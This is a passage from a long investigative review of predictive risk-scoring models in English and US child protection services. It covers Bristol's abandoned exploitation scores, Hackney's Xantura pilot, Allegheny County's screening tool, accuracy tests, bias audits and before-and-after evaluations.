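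The people running the system saw some of its dangers. One data scientist told the Cardiff researchers that workers might see a number, assume the computer must be right and "forget all of their professional knowledge", so the team avoided red, amber and green colours and the label "high risk". The data scientist also worried about feedback loops, in which a high score leads to police contact, which raises the score further. A year later, though, Insight Bristol was planning to let schools generate lists of pupils "flagged as at risk of CSE" (child sexual exploitation), the kind of label the team had tried to avoid.

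Staff also questioned the point of finding more children at risk when there were already too many to help. The team asked an internal ethics board how to choose ten people from a list of a hundred. The working answer was that the team should be able to justify each choice.

In 2018 the council had not evaluated how the scores affected decisions, and its interviewees blamed a lack of resources. It had checked the model's accuracy every week, but nobody had studied whether children were safer.

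### When the police dropped the council's data

The number of inputs to the model fell twice. By 2019 Insight Bristol wanted to cover neighbouring Somerset as well, but the two areas collected different data. The team retrained the model on the smaller set of indicators that both areas had, accepting less depth so that it could cover both. It was considering using separate models in future.

The police made the bigger change later, on a date that nobody has published. They stopped using Bristol's council data and built the scores from their own records alone, rather than keeping a fuller model for Bristol and a simpler one elsewhere. They wanted to use one method to score children across the whole force area, which covers five councils. To do that with social data they needed agreements with the other councils, and the negotiations stalled. This explanation comes from a 2023 review by Social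 Finance, a non-profit organisation, which Wilding and Burgess obtained.

Police records show who has committed a crime, suffered one or come to officers' attention. They contain much less about absence from school, family homelessness or social workers' concerns. After the change, the software would have had very little data for scoring a girl who was missing lessons and living in temporary housing but had never met a police officer.

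Council staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable "were not listed" in the results. One worker complained by email that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than people who had committed burglaries. Another had been checking the 30 names on the list one by one and emailing colleagues about them, but gave up because it took so much time. Others said they did not know where the numbers came from and would not cite them in a meeting.

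The council's model changed after it was tested. The council's "Very Strong" rating describes a model with a wide range of inputs, so it doesn't show how well a model built only on police records performs. In 2018 a data scientist had described an automatic alert that would prompt the team to rebuild the model if its accuracy fell below a threshold. None of the published accounts mentions whether the alert still worked after the switch or whether it ever went off. The council had chosen to build the system in-house to have, in the words of one of its staff, "complete control over everything", but by the end its workers were using scores that the police could change without the council's data or agreement.

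It is less certain how far accuracy fell, because nobody has published measurements from before and after the switch. The evidence is the known loss of inputs and the impressions of staff. The switch may also explain only part of the problem. If the council's guide is right, the criminal exploitation score never used council data, so the switch cannot be why staff found that exploited girls "don't come up", and that flaw would have been there from the start.

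### The 2023 review and the closure

Bristol and Somerset councils commissioned the Social Finance review together, because Somerset was planning a similar system. The reviewers were positive about the database, finding that child protection staff benefited from seeing a family's records in one place and that this could "lead to timelier responses". They called the risk scores the "weakest element" of the project and said that poor accuracy had limited their usefulness.

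The reviewers wanted to test the scores but could not find the source code or the list of variables. Rob Procter, a professor at the University of Warwick who advised the review, said the builders had not documented their process "in anything like sufficient detail". The best external check the scores ever had therefore relied on interviews and staff emails.

The council shut down both scores in May 2023, according to its answer to an information request by The Bristol Cable. It described them as "not fit for operational use". Replies to records requests suggest that neither the council nor the police kept any record of the decision. Outsiders cannot tell who made it, what evidence they had, or whether anyone went back to the children whom the scores had wrongly flagged or missed. The council did not answer when the Cable asked what it had done to address any harm.

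The council deserves credit for listening to staff who distrusted the scores and for shutting the scores down within months of the complaints reaching the reviewers, possibly sooner. But because it lacks records, Somerset and any other council considering a similar tool can learn very little from the failure.

### What the council told the public

Bristol City Council's web page about Insight Bristol briefly summarises the Social Finance review. The summary mentions a comprehensive view of each family's vulnerability, a significant saving of staff time and more timely support. The review did find these benefits in the database, but the summary leaves out the scores and the missing code. The review seems to have become public only after WIRED asked for it.

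The same page describes one predictive model, for teenagers at risk of leaving education and work, which the council still uses. This is consistent with a statement by Councillor Christine Townsend, who chairs the children's committee, that the council uses no other predictive analytics and that analytics has "never replaced professional human judgement". Yet in May 2026 the council's guide for residents, still on its website, listed three risk models "in operation", including the two that had closed three years earlier. A parent who found the guide would conclude that the council might still be scoring their child for risk of sexual exploitation.

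This looks more like neglect than concealment. Hurfurt, a critic of the system, found Bristol much more open than councils that had bought their software from private companies. But residents had no reliable way to find out which scores the council was using, which is the main thing such a guide should tell them.

### Did staff rely on the scores?

Davies, who has since retired, says that any harm would have been minimal because his staff never relied on the scores: "they didn't understand it and they didn't value it." Much of the testimony to Social Finance supports him, since workers who refused to mention a score in a meeting were unlikely to let it overrule their own judgment.

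His own team gave a different account at the time. A council document from around 2018 stated that staff had used the model to find the children with the highest scores and had "allocated 243 cases to key workers over the last year". In its 2019 award application, the team credited the same 243 cases to the model alongside other tools, and wrote that the risk scores played a "key role". Davies (2020) claimed "good adoption" across the council and its partners in a slide presentation, but was referring to the whole data system, not only the scores.

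The accounts may differ because a team applying for a prize has reason to stress its model's influence, while a retired manager answering questions about possible harm has reason to play it down. They could also describe different years. Workers may have acted on the scores around 2018, when the inputs were rich, and lost faith after the police switched to their own data. The worker who gave up checking 30 names had previously checked them. Davies can speak only for the council's staff. Operation Topaz built its lists partly from the scores, and little is public about what officers did with them.

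Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project since 2022, believes that the scores "seriously impacted some young people in the city". She gave the journalists no details that would let others weigh this against Davies's view. Neither can prove their view without a record of who opened a score and what they did next.

### Hackney and Xantura

The London borough of Hackney bought its system from a private company, Xantura. London Ventures, a programme run by the boroughs' joint body London Councils with the consultancy EY, supported the system. The programme advertised it in London Councils' *Venture Spotlight*, telling councils they could save about £120,000 in their Troubled Families teams and £150,000 in safeguarding teams, and avoid more than £700,000 in later costs by helping families sooner. CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System* lists Southwark and Thurrock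 as trialling it too.

Xantura's design differed from Bristol's. Xantura removed names from the data before processing it, and the risk model ran only after a trigger, such as worsening school exclusions alongside recent youth offending. If the risk passed a threshold, the software restored the names and sent a written report to a professional who already worked with the family. A developer told the Cardiff researchers that the report gave the reasons for concern rather than a rating of high, medium or low. This may make it easier for a worker to disagree with the report, though nobody tested whether it did.

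There was little evidence that the model worked. London Councils and EY said that over 80% of the Hackney households the model rated most at risk really were at risk. They did not define "at risk" or say how many families the model had missed. The developers said that they could validate the model but struggled to measure the effect of its alerts, because councils had no baseline for comparison.

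Hackney's account of how it used the system changed. In March 2018 Steve Liddicott, a head of service for children, told Community Care, a social work magazine, that after two years of testing the council was using the system to list 10 to 20 families each month. The council also reported that alerts had led to early interventions. In October 2019 it ended the project. Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019) reports that the council now said the alerts had run alongside its usual work and had prompted no action. The system had found seven children, not already known to the council, who might benefit from early help. By then Hackney had paid Xantura £361,400 over four years, of which a grant covered £91,400.

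The two accounts cannot both be fully right. The later one is probably closer to the truth, because it is more modest and came from a council that no longer had a product to promote. If so, other councils could read the 2018 report of interventions as an early success story, and perhaps act on it, before anyone had checked it.

A Hackney spokesperson explained the council's decision by saying that the data had been more limited than expected and of uneven quality, and that the results were not useful enough to justify more spending. This was a judgement of value rather than a measurement of the effect on children, but Bristol's public record contains nothing as direct.

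Hackney had not told families that it was using their data in this way, saying that this could prejudice the work. The council also refused to say which datasets the system used because Xantura considered the information commercially sensitive, an objection the company later dropped. *Is it right to use AI to identify children at risk* (SwissCognitive, 2019), a reprint of a Guardian article, quotes Xantura's chief executive as saying that councils chose the data: "We don't decide what databases to trawl – the client does."

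### Thurrock, Camden and the rest

Xantura also worked with councils other than Hackney. In late 2019 it was still working with Thurrock and had recently worked with Barking and Dagenham. A year earlier, The Guardian's *Councils use 377,000 people's data in efforts to predict child abuse* (2018) reported that Newham had built its own system and that Brent was developing one to predict which young people gangs might exploit. None of this reporting covers the systems' results, and when a council renews a contract without announcing it, the renewal is no easier to trace than a lapse.

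Camden was more cautious. It linked 16 of its databases so that staff, including those in its multi-agency safeguarding hub, could see a child's or household's contacts with the council in one place. It did not score children, and its officials told the Cardiff researchers that they were wary of profiling individuals. Camden estimated that the linked records had saved £800,000 by exposing illegal subletting of council homes, a saving unrelated to child protection. In Bristol's review, Social Finance found the linked records useful and the scores weak, so Bristol might have kept most of the benefit without scoring children.

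In January 2020, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues published *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, commissioned by What Works for Children's Social Care. They consulted 31 people from councils, industry and interest groups and held a workshop with ten family members who had been through the system. They asked whether councils should use machine learning in children's social care at all before asking how to do it well. They argued that budget cuts, organisations that were not ready, and data that carried forward a history of poverty and discrimination might make its use unjustifiable.

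Bristol had all three to some degree. Cuts were part of the reason for the project, its builders did not document their work, and the model's inputs included data on benefits and free school meals. This does not prove the scores were unfair, and the reviewers did not assess Bristol's model, but their warning about readiness describes the failure well. Davies later said his team had good motives but "didn't have the capacity that it probably needed".

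The review made eight recommendations, including asking families for consent and setting national rules for the responsible design and use of these models. The government published guidance in 2024. In 2026 Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, responded to the Bristol findings by calling for "clear national standards and independent oversight", which suggests she did not think the guidance had provided them.

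### How much nobody knows

No one knows how many English councils have scored children. *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* (University of Bristol) cites a study that counted 53 councils using predictive systems for families, but that count includes predictions of debt, homelessness and ill health. Gillies, Gardner and colleagues (2021) found no central record of what each council was doing with linked data, even though the government was offering money for more of this work.

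The Cardiff researchers sent information requests to councils across the country and got useful replies to fewer than a quarter of them, even with "useful" defined broadly. Of the 85 useful replies to their general request, ten included contracts, six included training manuals and three included impact assessments. For Bristol, the police released performance data for 13 risk models, with more than 36,000 scores in all, but the journalists do not say whether the two exploitation models are among them.

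Families have even less information. A Bristol mother told The Bristol Cable that, after a man assaulted her 14-year-old son outside his school, the police referred the boy to social services as being at risk of exploitation. She asked the council what information it held on him. The council asked for a letter of consent from the boy's school email account, and eventually sent her some information about the incident but nothing that showed what the databases contained. She has no way of finding out whether a score had anything to do with her son's referral.

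## Tests on past records: what the accuracy figures show

Nobody can retest Bristol's exploitation scores now that the code is missing. Allegheny County's developers published enough for outsiders to cross-check their figures. Two English studies, from 2020 and 2023, give results for similar models built on council data.

### Two versions of the Allegheny model

The developers built version 1 from 76,964 records, each covering one child on one referral between April 2010 and April 2014. On about 13,000 investigated records that they had held back, the removal model had an AUC of 0.76. The companion model, which predicted another report after a screen-out, reached 0.72. The developers then sorted all the referrals into the tool's four risk groups. The method report that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published gives these results:

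| Version 1 risk group | Share of referrals | Foster care within two years | Investigated at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 24% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 36% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 49% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% | 75% |
| All referrals | 100% | 9.7% | 47% |

Referrals in the model's top group ended in removal at 12 times the rate of those in the bottom group, so the model does sort referrals by their chance of removal. However, more than three quarters of the "mandatory" referrals did not end in foster care.

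The reported precision of the flag rose from 22.3% in version 1 to 47.6% in version 2, almost entirely because the developers changed which referrals they counted. The first figure covers every referral, including those that staff closed, while the second covers only investigated referrals, where removal is about twice as common. Dividing each figure by the removal rate among the referrals it covers shows that, in both versions, a flagged referral was about 2.3 times as likely as an average one to end in removal. The share of removals that the flag caught was also about the same (roughly 55% for version 1 and 53.7% for version 2), and so was the AUC.

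Version 2 may still be the better model, because the figures for version 1 were too generous. Some of the figures included records the developers had used to build it, and the records held back for testing included siblings of children in the training data. Siblings on one referral share an address and a parent's jail record, and a court that removes one will often remove the other. A flexible model can learn to recognise these families and score well on the test without learning anything useful about new ones.

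A random forest that the developers tried in January 2017 had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.77 for the regression then in use. When Vaithianathan and colleagues kept siblings together in splitting the data for version 2, the random forest's AUC was 0.76, level with the much simpler LASSO model. They had also changed the input data, so the siblings may not account for the whole fall. But a county that had bought a model because of the 0.88 would have been badly misled by an honest mistake in splitting the data.

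The developers also compared version 1 with simple rules, such as flagging any referral on which someone had at least two other referrals in the past year. That rule flags 21% of referrals, and 15% of those ended in removal. Of the 21% that the model scored highest, 27% ended in removal. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same records. A comparison with the Structured Decision Making checklist in California also favoured the model, but that study followed families for only 18 months, and removals there were about half as common.

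The most important comparison is with the staff who screen referrals. Of the children whose referrals staff investigated in those years, 13% entered foster care within two years, against 5% of those whose referrals staff closed. The model's top two groups, which also make up about half of all referrals, had a rate of about 15%, and the bottom two about 3%. So the model sorted referrals somewhat better than the staff did. The true gap is probably wider, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal, which makes the staff's predictions look better than they were. Even so, the model's advantage over staff is much smaller than the difference in outcomes between scores of 20 and 1 would suggest.

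Version 2's low-risk label also deserves some caution. Among the investigated referrals that would have qualified for it, 7.6% ended in removal. This figure supports the county's decisions to keep the label narrow and to let screeners depart from it freely.

### Injuries as an outside check

All these figures share the weakness of treating removal as the right answer. A caseworker who sees three earlier referrals may worry more about a family, whether or not the child is in danger. A model that counts earlier referrals will then predict the caseworker's decisions well and look accurate, even if earlier referrals have nothing to do with harm. Caseworkers' reactions to referrals are a much less plausible explanation when a model predicts injuries recorded by hospital doctors.

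For version 1, the developers matched 64,371 referred children to the records of the Pittsburgh children's hospital and found at least one visit for about a quarter of them. They used each child's highest score. Among children who scored 20, 3.14% had come to the hospital after a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who scored 1, a 17-fold difference. The difference was 21-fold for self-inflicted injuries, but only 1.4-fold for accidental falls (5.25% against 3.79%).

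The gap between assaults and falls is the most persuasive part of this test, because both kinds of injury should have risen together if high scores merely picked out families who use hospitals a lot. But the test counted hospital visits from any date between 2002 and 2015, so an assault could have prompted the referral that produced the high score. Children with many referrals also had more chances to get a high score.

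Version 2 had a stricter test, which counted only hospital visits after the referral. The test used odds ratios, which compare the odds of a visit for flagged children with the odds for the rest. A ratio of 1 means the flag is unrelated to the visits.

| Hospital visit after a high-risk referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
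| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These ratios are far below 17 and 21, partly because they compare a large flagged group with everyone else instead of the two ends of the scale with each other. They still show that flagged children later had more injuries, which is the best evidence that the model measures something besides the agency's habits.

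Cancer worked less well as a placebo than Vaithianathan and colleagues suggest. They concluded that it had no strong link with the score, and the 95% confidence interval for all children together (0.95 to 1.61) includes 1. For non-Black children, however, the interval is 1.16 to 2.43, and the ratio for cancer is slightly higher than the ratio for abuse. Childhood cancer is rare, so this could be chance, or the score could partly reflect which families use this hospital.

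The differences by race are more troubling because they appear for every type of injury. A flag is a weaker predictor of later injury for Black children than for non-Black children. One would expect this if part of a Black child's score came from the family's contact with public agencies rather than from danger, but it could have other causes, such as more injuries among Black children who were not flagged.

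The developers later published a fuller version in *JAMA Pediatrics*, which their university, AUT, announced in *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*. In that study, 2.0 in every 100 children in the top 5% of scores had a hospital visit for an injury linked to abuse, compared with 0.2 in the bottom half. The other 98 in 100 children in the top group had no such visit. The study found no link between the score and cancer.

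Deaths and near-deaths are too rare to be a strong test of the score. Half of the 18 scored referrals made more than 50 days before a death or near-death scored 15 or more, but this is weak support because the average referral scored about 13. In version 2, each extra point on the score was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, or about 1.4 more per 1,000 across the whole scale. The link is statistically significant but too weak for a hotline to identify which children will die.

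Researchers have also made this kind of check outside Allegheny. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2018) announced a study of a model that scores children at birth, and the model identified the children most likely to have been hospitalised or to have died by the age of three. Injuries are still a poor match for most hotline work, because most of the referrals that Allegheny scores allege neglect. Only about a dozen of the hospital cases in the version 1 study had a code for abandonment or neglect. A child who is left hungry or alone may never appear in an emergency department, so the hospital check leaves the most common kind of allegation largely untested.

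### The What Works test

In 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, the English research centre that had commissioned the ethics review, built its own models for four councils and decided in advance what would count as success. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. Staff in each council chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all. Most of the outcomes were about whether a case would escalate within a set time, for instance whether a child whose case had been closed with "no further action" would come back within a year and then need a child protection plan or go into care.

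The councils supplied between three and seven years of data, according to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. The researchers tried four model designs. Some included text from social workers' reports and assessments, which they hoped would give a fuller picture of a family than dates and categories. Some used only earlier cases to predict later ones, as a tool in live use has to.

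Seven of the eight outcomes happened in only 2% to 7% of cases, and the eighth in at most 17%. When outcomes are this rare, a model can get a fairly high AUC largely by giving low scores to the many children who are not at risk, so the team used average precision instead. To calculate it, researchers set the cut-off so high that the model flags only the top-ranked case, then lower it step by step and record the precision each time the model flags another child with the outcome. The score is the average of those figures. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate, which is 0.05 if 5% of cases have the outcome.

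The team set the pass mark at 0.65, lower than it said it would recommend for a model in real use. None of the 24 reported models met that mark. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten children they flagged were not at risk. For example, if 50 children were at risk in a group of 1,000 cases, a model with these average error rates would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss the other 40 at-risk children.

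The researchers warned that a social worker might drop a real concern if the model raised no flag. Adding text from case records did not reliably help, which surprised Michael Sanders, the centre's director, because an earlier study he had worked on in a single borough had found a large benefit. He suspected that text becomes less useful over time as staff leave and the way they write up cases changes. More cases might have improved the results for just over half of the models, but using older records was unlikely to.

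The result is credible because the team fixed its test beforehand and had no product to sell. Sanders also told Community Care that the evidence had changed his view of the technology. But 0.65 is a hard threshold to meet when outcomes are this rare, and the Allegheny model would almost certainly have missed it too. In the Allegheny test data, only about 55% of referrals in the top band ended in removal, and precision generally falls as the cut-off is lowered. The study therefore does not show that Allegheny's model is better than the English ones.

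Only ten of the 24 English models had an AUC above 0.65, compared with 0.76 for Allegheny's model. One likely reason is that Allegheny's model could draw on jail, probation and birth records for everyone named in a call. Claudia Megele, who chaired a network of principal social workers, told Community Care that council data often lacked the depth and structure such systems need.

### Early help in Leicestershire

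A figure such as "four out of five missed" depends heavily on the cut-off, as a later study shows. *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning* (Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues, 2023) used 14,360 records of young people whom Leicestershire County Council had assessed for early help between 2019 and 2022. The inputs were mostly school data, such as absence, exclusions, free school meals and special educational needs. The main model predicted whether council staff had chosen early help, the most intensive of their three options, which they did in 33% of cases.

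The researchers first set the models to flag a child only when the estimated probability was above 0.5, then lowered the cut-off to identify more children.

| Model and cut-off | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 0.50 | 16% | 50% |
| Logistic regression, 0.25 | 82% | 38% |
| Gradient boosting, 0.50 | 11% | 53% |
| Gradient boosting, 0.27 | 81% | 38% |

The model is of little use at either cut-off. At the higher one it misses more than four children in five, which is as poor as the What Works average. At the lower one it finds most of them, but flags about 72% of everyone. Offering early help to every young person assessed would give a precision of 33%, and the model adds only five percentage points to that. The model's AUC on the held-back records was 0.63. A second model, for less intensive help, had a precision of 61%, which is hardly better than flagging everyone,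 since 57% of the young people received that help.

Lima Neto and colleagues describe the early help model's ability as moderate. They suggest that councils could show staff its output alongside the case notes when they decide what help to offer, but say that using it to drive referrals would not be justifiable. Their advice on referrals is easier to defend than their suggestion about case notes, because the model flags nearly three quarters of cases, so a flag gives staff little information.

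The researchers also checked for bias by comparing false negative rates, the share of children with the outcome whom the model missed, across groups. The early help model missed 19% of girls and 16% of boys, a difference that could be chance, and its rates for richer and poorer areas were also fairly close. The model for less intensive help had a much larger gap by age, missing 38% of the children under seven and a half who had received such help but only 3% of those over twelve and a half. Standard methods for evening out such gaps often did so by raising the number of missed children overall, a common problem because it is easier to make a model worse for the other groups than to improve it for the weak one.

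### Children whose outcomes nobody saw

Developers can test a model only on cases with a recorded outcome. In their first report, the Allegheny developers said they would have liked two years of data on children whom nobody investigated, helped or removed after the first call. Hospitals predicting readmission can come close to this by studying patients who received no care after they went home. No child protection agency has such data, because staff act on about half of the calls, and the other half worried them less.

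Screeners' decisions can bias a model even when two families look identical in the database. Suppose a teacher reports two children with the same recorded history, and in one case mentions that a grandmother has just moved in. The screener closes that referral and investigates the other, and a court later removes the second child. The database doesn't include the grandmother, so a model trained on investigated cases links this history to removal and gives both children the same high score. Across thousands of referrals, the investigated cases will tend to be more serious than their records suggest, so the model will overstate the risk for the kind of family that screeners used to turn away.

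Staff closed a quarter of the referrals in version 1's "mandatory" group without an investigation. If the same was true of version 2's flagged referrals, the published precision of 47.6% covers only the three quarters that were investigated. Precision across all flagged referrals would be about 36% if investigating the rest would have led to no removals, and about 61% if it would have led to removal in every case. Both extremes are unlikely, but the test data do not show where between them the true figure falls.

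Version 1 dealt with part of the problem through its second model, which was trained on closed referrals. After the developers dropped that model, the tool was no longer trained on any referrals that staff had closed, although it scores such referrals every day. Perhaps the most useful feature of the hospital check is that it includes them. The hospital sees children whether or not the county investigated them, so the comparison covered all 82,211 records instead of only the 45,801 investigated ones.

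The Leicestershire study has a similar gap at an earlier stage, because its records cover only young people already referred for an assessment. Another 23,420 had never been referred, and the researchers acknowledged that some of them perhaps should have been. One use the researchers hoped for was finding unreferred families, but a model trained only on referred young people could not safely do this.

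### Learning the agency's own decisions

The second limit is that the models learn partly from the agency's own past decisions. The Allegheny developers warned in 2017 against a model that would reproduce the past decisions of hotline staff. To move away from that, they chose to predict removal, which comes later and needs a judge. But many of the model's inputs are still records of what the agency did. Version 2 gives weight to the number of times the county opened a case on the family in the past 180, 365 and 548 days, to the child's earlier spells in foster care, and to several counts of earlier referrals.

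A high score can therefore raise a child's later scores. Suppose a child scores 18, so the software sets the referral to be screened in, and an investigator visits and opens a case. When a neighbour calls again eight months later, the family has one more case opening on its record. If case openings carry a positive weight, as one would expect, the child now scores higher, even if nothing at home has changed. The county gives out the weights only on request, so readers of the published list cannot tell how large the effect is.

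Flags can also affect the data later used to train the model, though more slowly. An investigation is normally the first step towards a removal, so a flag that causes more investigations will probably cause some extra removals. If the developers then retrain the model on records from those years, the flagged children will have a high removal rate. The flag will look accurate partly because staff followed it, and this effect will grow if they follow it more often.

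This second loop does not appear to have affected the first two versions. The developers trained both on referrals made before August 2014 and, for version 2, stopped counting removals on 31 July 2016, the day before the tool went live. The tool therefore did not influence the accuracy figures for version 2, although it did influence the scores that version gave in daily use. Nobody outside the county can tell whether the loop affected version 3, because the published method reports do not cover it. An agency that retrains a model on records from after its launch should at least publish separate results for referrals where staff departed from the score, and repeat the check against injuries.

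Many of the outcomes predicted in the English studies are decisions that a council can make without a judge. Most of the What Works models predicted whether a child would go onto a protection plan, which needs no court order, or into care, which may need one. The Leicestershire model predicted the council's choice of service. The accuracy figures treat the staff's decisions as correct, so a child counted as wrongly flagged may be one whom staff overlooked, and a prediction counted as correct may only reproduce the staff's judgment.

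### The 2023 audit

Accuracy tests take a model's design as given. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians, examined the design itself. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats the developers' technical choices as policy decisions, the kind a county would normally have to defend in public. The choices of which records to use, whose records count and how to present the result all change who gets investigated, even if the AUC stays the same.

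According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, the choices they criticised include "risk by association", collecting too much data, and giving families no way to amend old records. The developers' list of variables supports the first criticism. A child's score depends on the jail and probation records of parents, alleged perpetrators and other children on the call. The referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child, so a call about a younger child can lead to an investigation of the household because of a teenage sibling's probation record.

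The third criticism is right about only some variables. HRDAG (2023) quotes the audit team as saying that certain predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families. In version 2, the general counts of past referrals go back at most 548 days, and months in jail go back three years. But the model also counts, with no time limit, a child's earlier referrals for certain allegations, such as medical neglect. It records whether an alleged perpetrator had ever been in the county jail, and whether anyone on the call had ever used mental health services. A mother who saw a therapist at 19 will still have that record at 40, although the model also counts the days since her last appointment, which may soften the effect.

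Mental health records also explain much of the finding on disability. The audit found that the tool could label households with a disabled member as higher risk than households without one, according to the ACLU of Florida. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reported that Robin Frank, a family lawyer, had complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The complaint does not show that the score influenced his case, and it is unclear how a parent in his position could find out whether it did.

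The audit's most important claim is that the developers could have built the tool, or shown its results to screeners, in ways that were less discriminatory with no meaningful loss of accuracy. If so, the county cannot defend the disparities as necessary to protect children. The developers' own comparison of four methods gives this claim only slight support, because the differences are small. Three of the methods had practically the same AUC. Of those three, LASSO, which the county chose, had the highest figure for Black children under the high-risk flag, at 36.8%, and XGBoost had the lowest, at 35.2%. The developers describe this figure in their table as the share of flagged children who are Black, but in their text as the share of Black children who are flagged, so it is unclear which one it measures. They preferred LASSO partly because staff could maintain it more easily.

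The auditors say they sent a draft to the county and the tool's designers and never received a response. The closest thing to an answer is in the version 2 method report, published four years earlier. In it, Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that flagged Black children were 3.1 times as likely to be removed as unflagged Black children, compared with 3.2 times for non-Black children. They concluded that the flag picked out similarly risky groups. They thought the scores of non-Black children were, if anything, slightly too high, since those children were removed less often than Black children with the same score.

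That defence is sound if removals are a fair measure of danger. If courts and caseworkers removed Black children more readily than white children in the same circumstances, a model that predicts removals equally well for both groups would pass the developers' test and still be unfair. The hospital figures are better evidence here because they do not depend on removals, and they showed a weaker link for Black children. They do not prove that the scores are biased, but they mean that the equal removal rates cannot settle the question. The county said nothing about the audit, so the question remained unresolved.

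### How much researchers report

Reviews of the field suggest that these gaps are common. Hall's systematic review examined how researchers building child welfare models handled ethics, equity, bias and performance. It starts from the position that people make child welfare decisions unreliably and inconsistently, and that models meant to be fairer can also amplify bias. Saxena and colleagues found that much of the field's work is about predicting maltreatment, so it matters a lot how well such studies report their errors.

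Clayton and colleagues advise councils to ask for a model's false positives, false negatives, and level of bias against particular groups before they buy or use it. The reports on Allegheny's version 2 and on Leicestershire contain all three. The few figures published for Bristol and Hackney are much harder to interpret. The models with the fullest public record are therefore not typical, and the weak results from Leicestershire are known only because the researchers published them.

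Of the four fuller reports, only Allegheny's compares risk scores with an outcome recorded outside the agency. English researchers could make the same comparison if councils and hospitals agreed to link their data. It would not require new software or changes to how social workers handle cases.

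## Trials and before-and-after studies of tools in use

Six research groups have studied what happened once workers could see the scores. Two ran randomised trials, in which chance decided whether workers saw a family's score, so any later difference between the two sets of families should come from the score. The other four compared earlier years with later ones, mornings with afternoons, or some counties with others, and had to rule out other explanations for any differences.

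Developers were involved in much of this research. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team that developed Allegheny County's tool, co-wrote two of the six studies. Vaithianathan's research centre in Auckland also built the model for one of the trials and handled its random assignment. Allegheny County hired outside evaluators for its own evaluations.

### Allegheny County before and after launch

Stanford University won the contract for the impact evaluation of Allegheny County's tool. Foundations, including the Richard King Mellon Foundation, helped pay for the tool and its evaluations. In March 2017 the county's Department of Human Services expected the results within the year, but the Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, finished two years later.

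The study compared about 31,000 children on neglect-type referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. It left out the four months in between because the software at first gave a score only if a child on the call already had a county record. The county soon dropped that rule because newborns seldom have a record, even when their parents have long histories with the county.

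The study's main measure, accuracy, was the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case or already had one open, or whom somebody reported again within 60 days. After adjustment for changes in the families being reported, this share rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, or about 24 more children a month. For children whose referrals staff closed without an investigation, accuracy meant that nobody reported them again within 60 days. That share fell from 84.7% to 83.5%, or about 11 fewer children a month, although a fall of that size could be chance.

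Both parts of the measure depend on people's decisions, since the county decides whether to open a case and a caller decides whether to make a repeat report. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services stopped predicting repeat reports when it replaced version 1 of the tool, because they can reflect things other than serious harm. The evaluators therefore judged the tool partly by an outcome that the county had stopped using to build it.

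Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince ran an interrupted time series to see how long the gain lasted. This method fits a line to the monthly figures before a change, extends it, and measures how far the later figures depart from it. Accuracy rose by 10.2 percentage points at launch and then fell by about 0.47 points a month. By March 2018, the last month with full follow-up, fitted accuracy was roughly 44%, compared with an average of 43% before the tool.

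The amount of the gain left by March 2018 depends on what would have happened without the tool. If accuracy would have stayed level, about 3 of the 10 points remained, and at the same pace the rest would have disappeared around October 2018, just before the county retired version 1. But accuracy had been falling by 0.19 points a month before launch, although that slope could be chance. If that decline would have continued, about 6 points remained. The evaluators wrote that the improvement had "attenuated somewhat over time", a mild description of a 40% to 70% loss in 15 months.

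Almost all of the improvement was among white children. The share of their investigations that led to further action rose from 43.0% to 49.5%, while the share for Black children stayed at about 45.5%. Investigations of Black children had been slightly more likely than those of white children to lead to further action before the tool, and were four percentage points less likely to afterwards.

The county had also hoped for more consistent decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince looked at the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in both periods and found no significant change in how much their decisions differed. However, these 11 diverged from their colleagues. Before the tool, both groups sent 48% of children for investigation. Afterwards the 11 sent 53% and the others 36%. The two groups may have handled different calls, but seeing the same scores did not keep their investigation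 rates similar.

At the same time, the county stopped requiring a home visit before the screening decision for most children aged four to six, and it gave screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, a larger role in recommending what to do. Either change could have affected the figures. The evaluators concluded that the tool had a modest positive effect on some screening outcomes, which is about as much as the design can support.

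### The later version

The second evaluation covered the model and rules in force from October 2019. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared 20,114 children on neglect-type reports in that period with 31,379 from 2015 and 2016, and followed them for 180 days. They added a check using abuse reports. State law requires the county to investigate these whatever the score, so a change in what happened after them probably has some cause other than the tool.

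| Change from 2015–16 | After investigated neglect-type reports | After abuse reports, where the score played no part |
|---|---|---|
| County provided services after the investigation | Down 8 points (20%) | Down 3.8 points (18%) |
| Child removed from home within 180 days | Down 2.7 points (33%) | Down 1.5 points (33%) |
| Another report within 180 days | Down 1.2 points (4%) | No significant change |

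Removals fell by a third after both neglect-type reports and abuse reports, so something other than the tool was probably reducing removals across the whole agency. The fall in percentage points was larger for neglect-type reports, so the tool may have contributed, but the similar proportional falls give no reason to think so.

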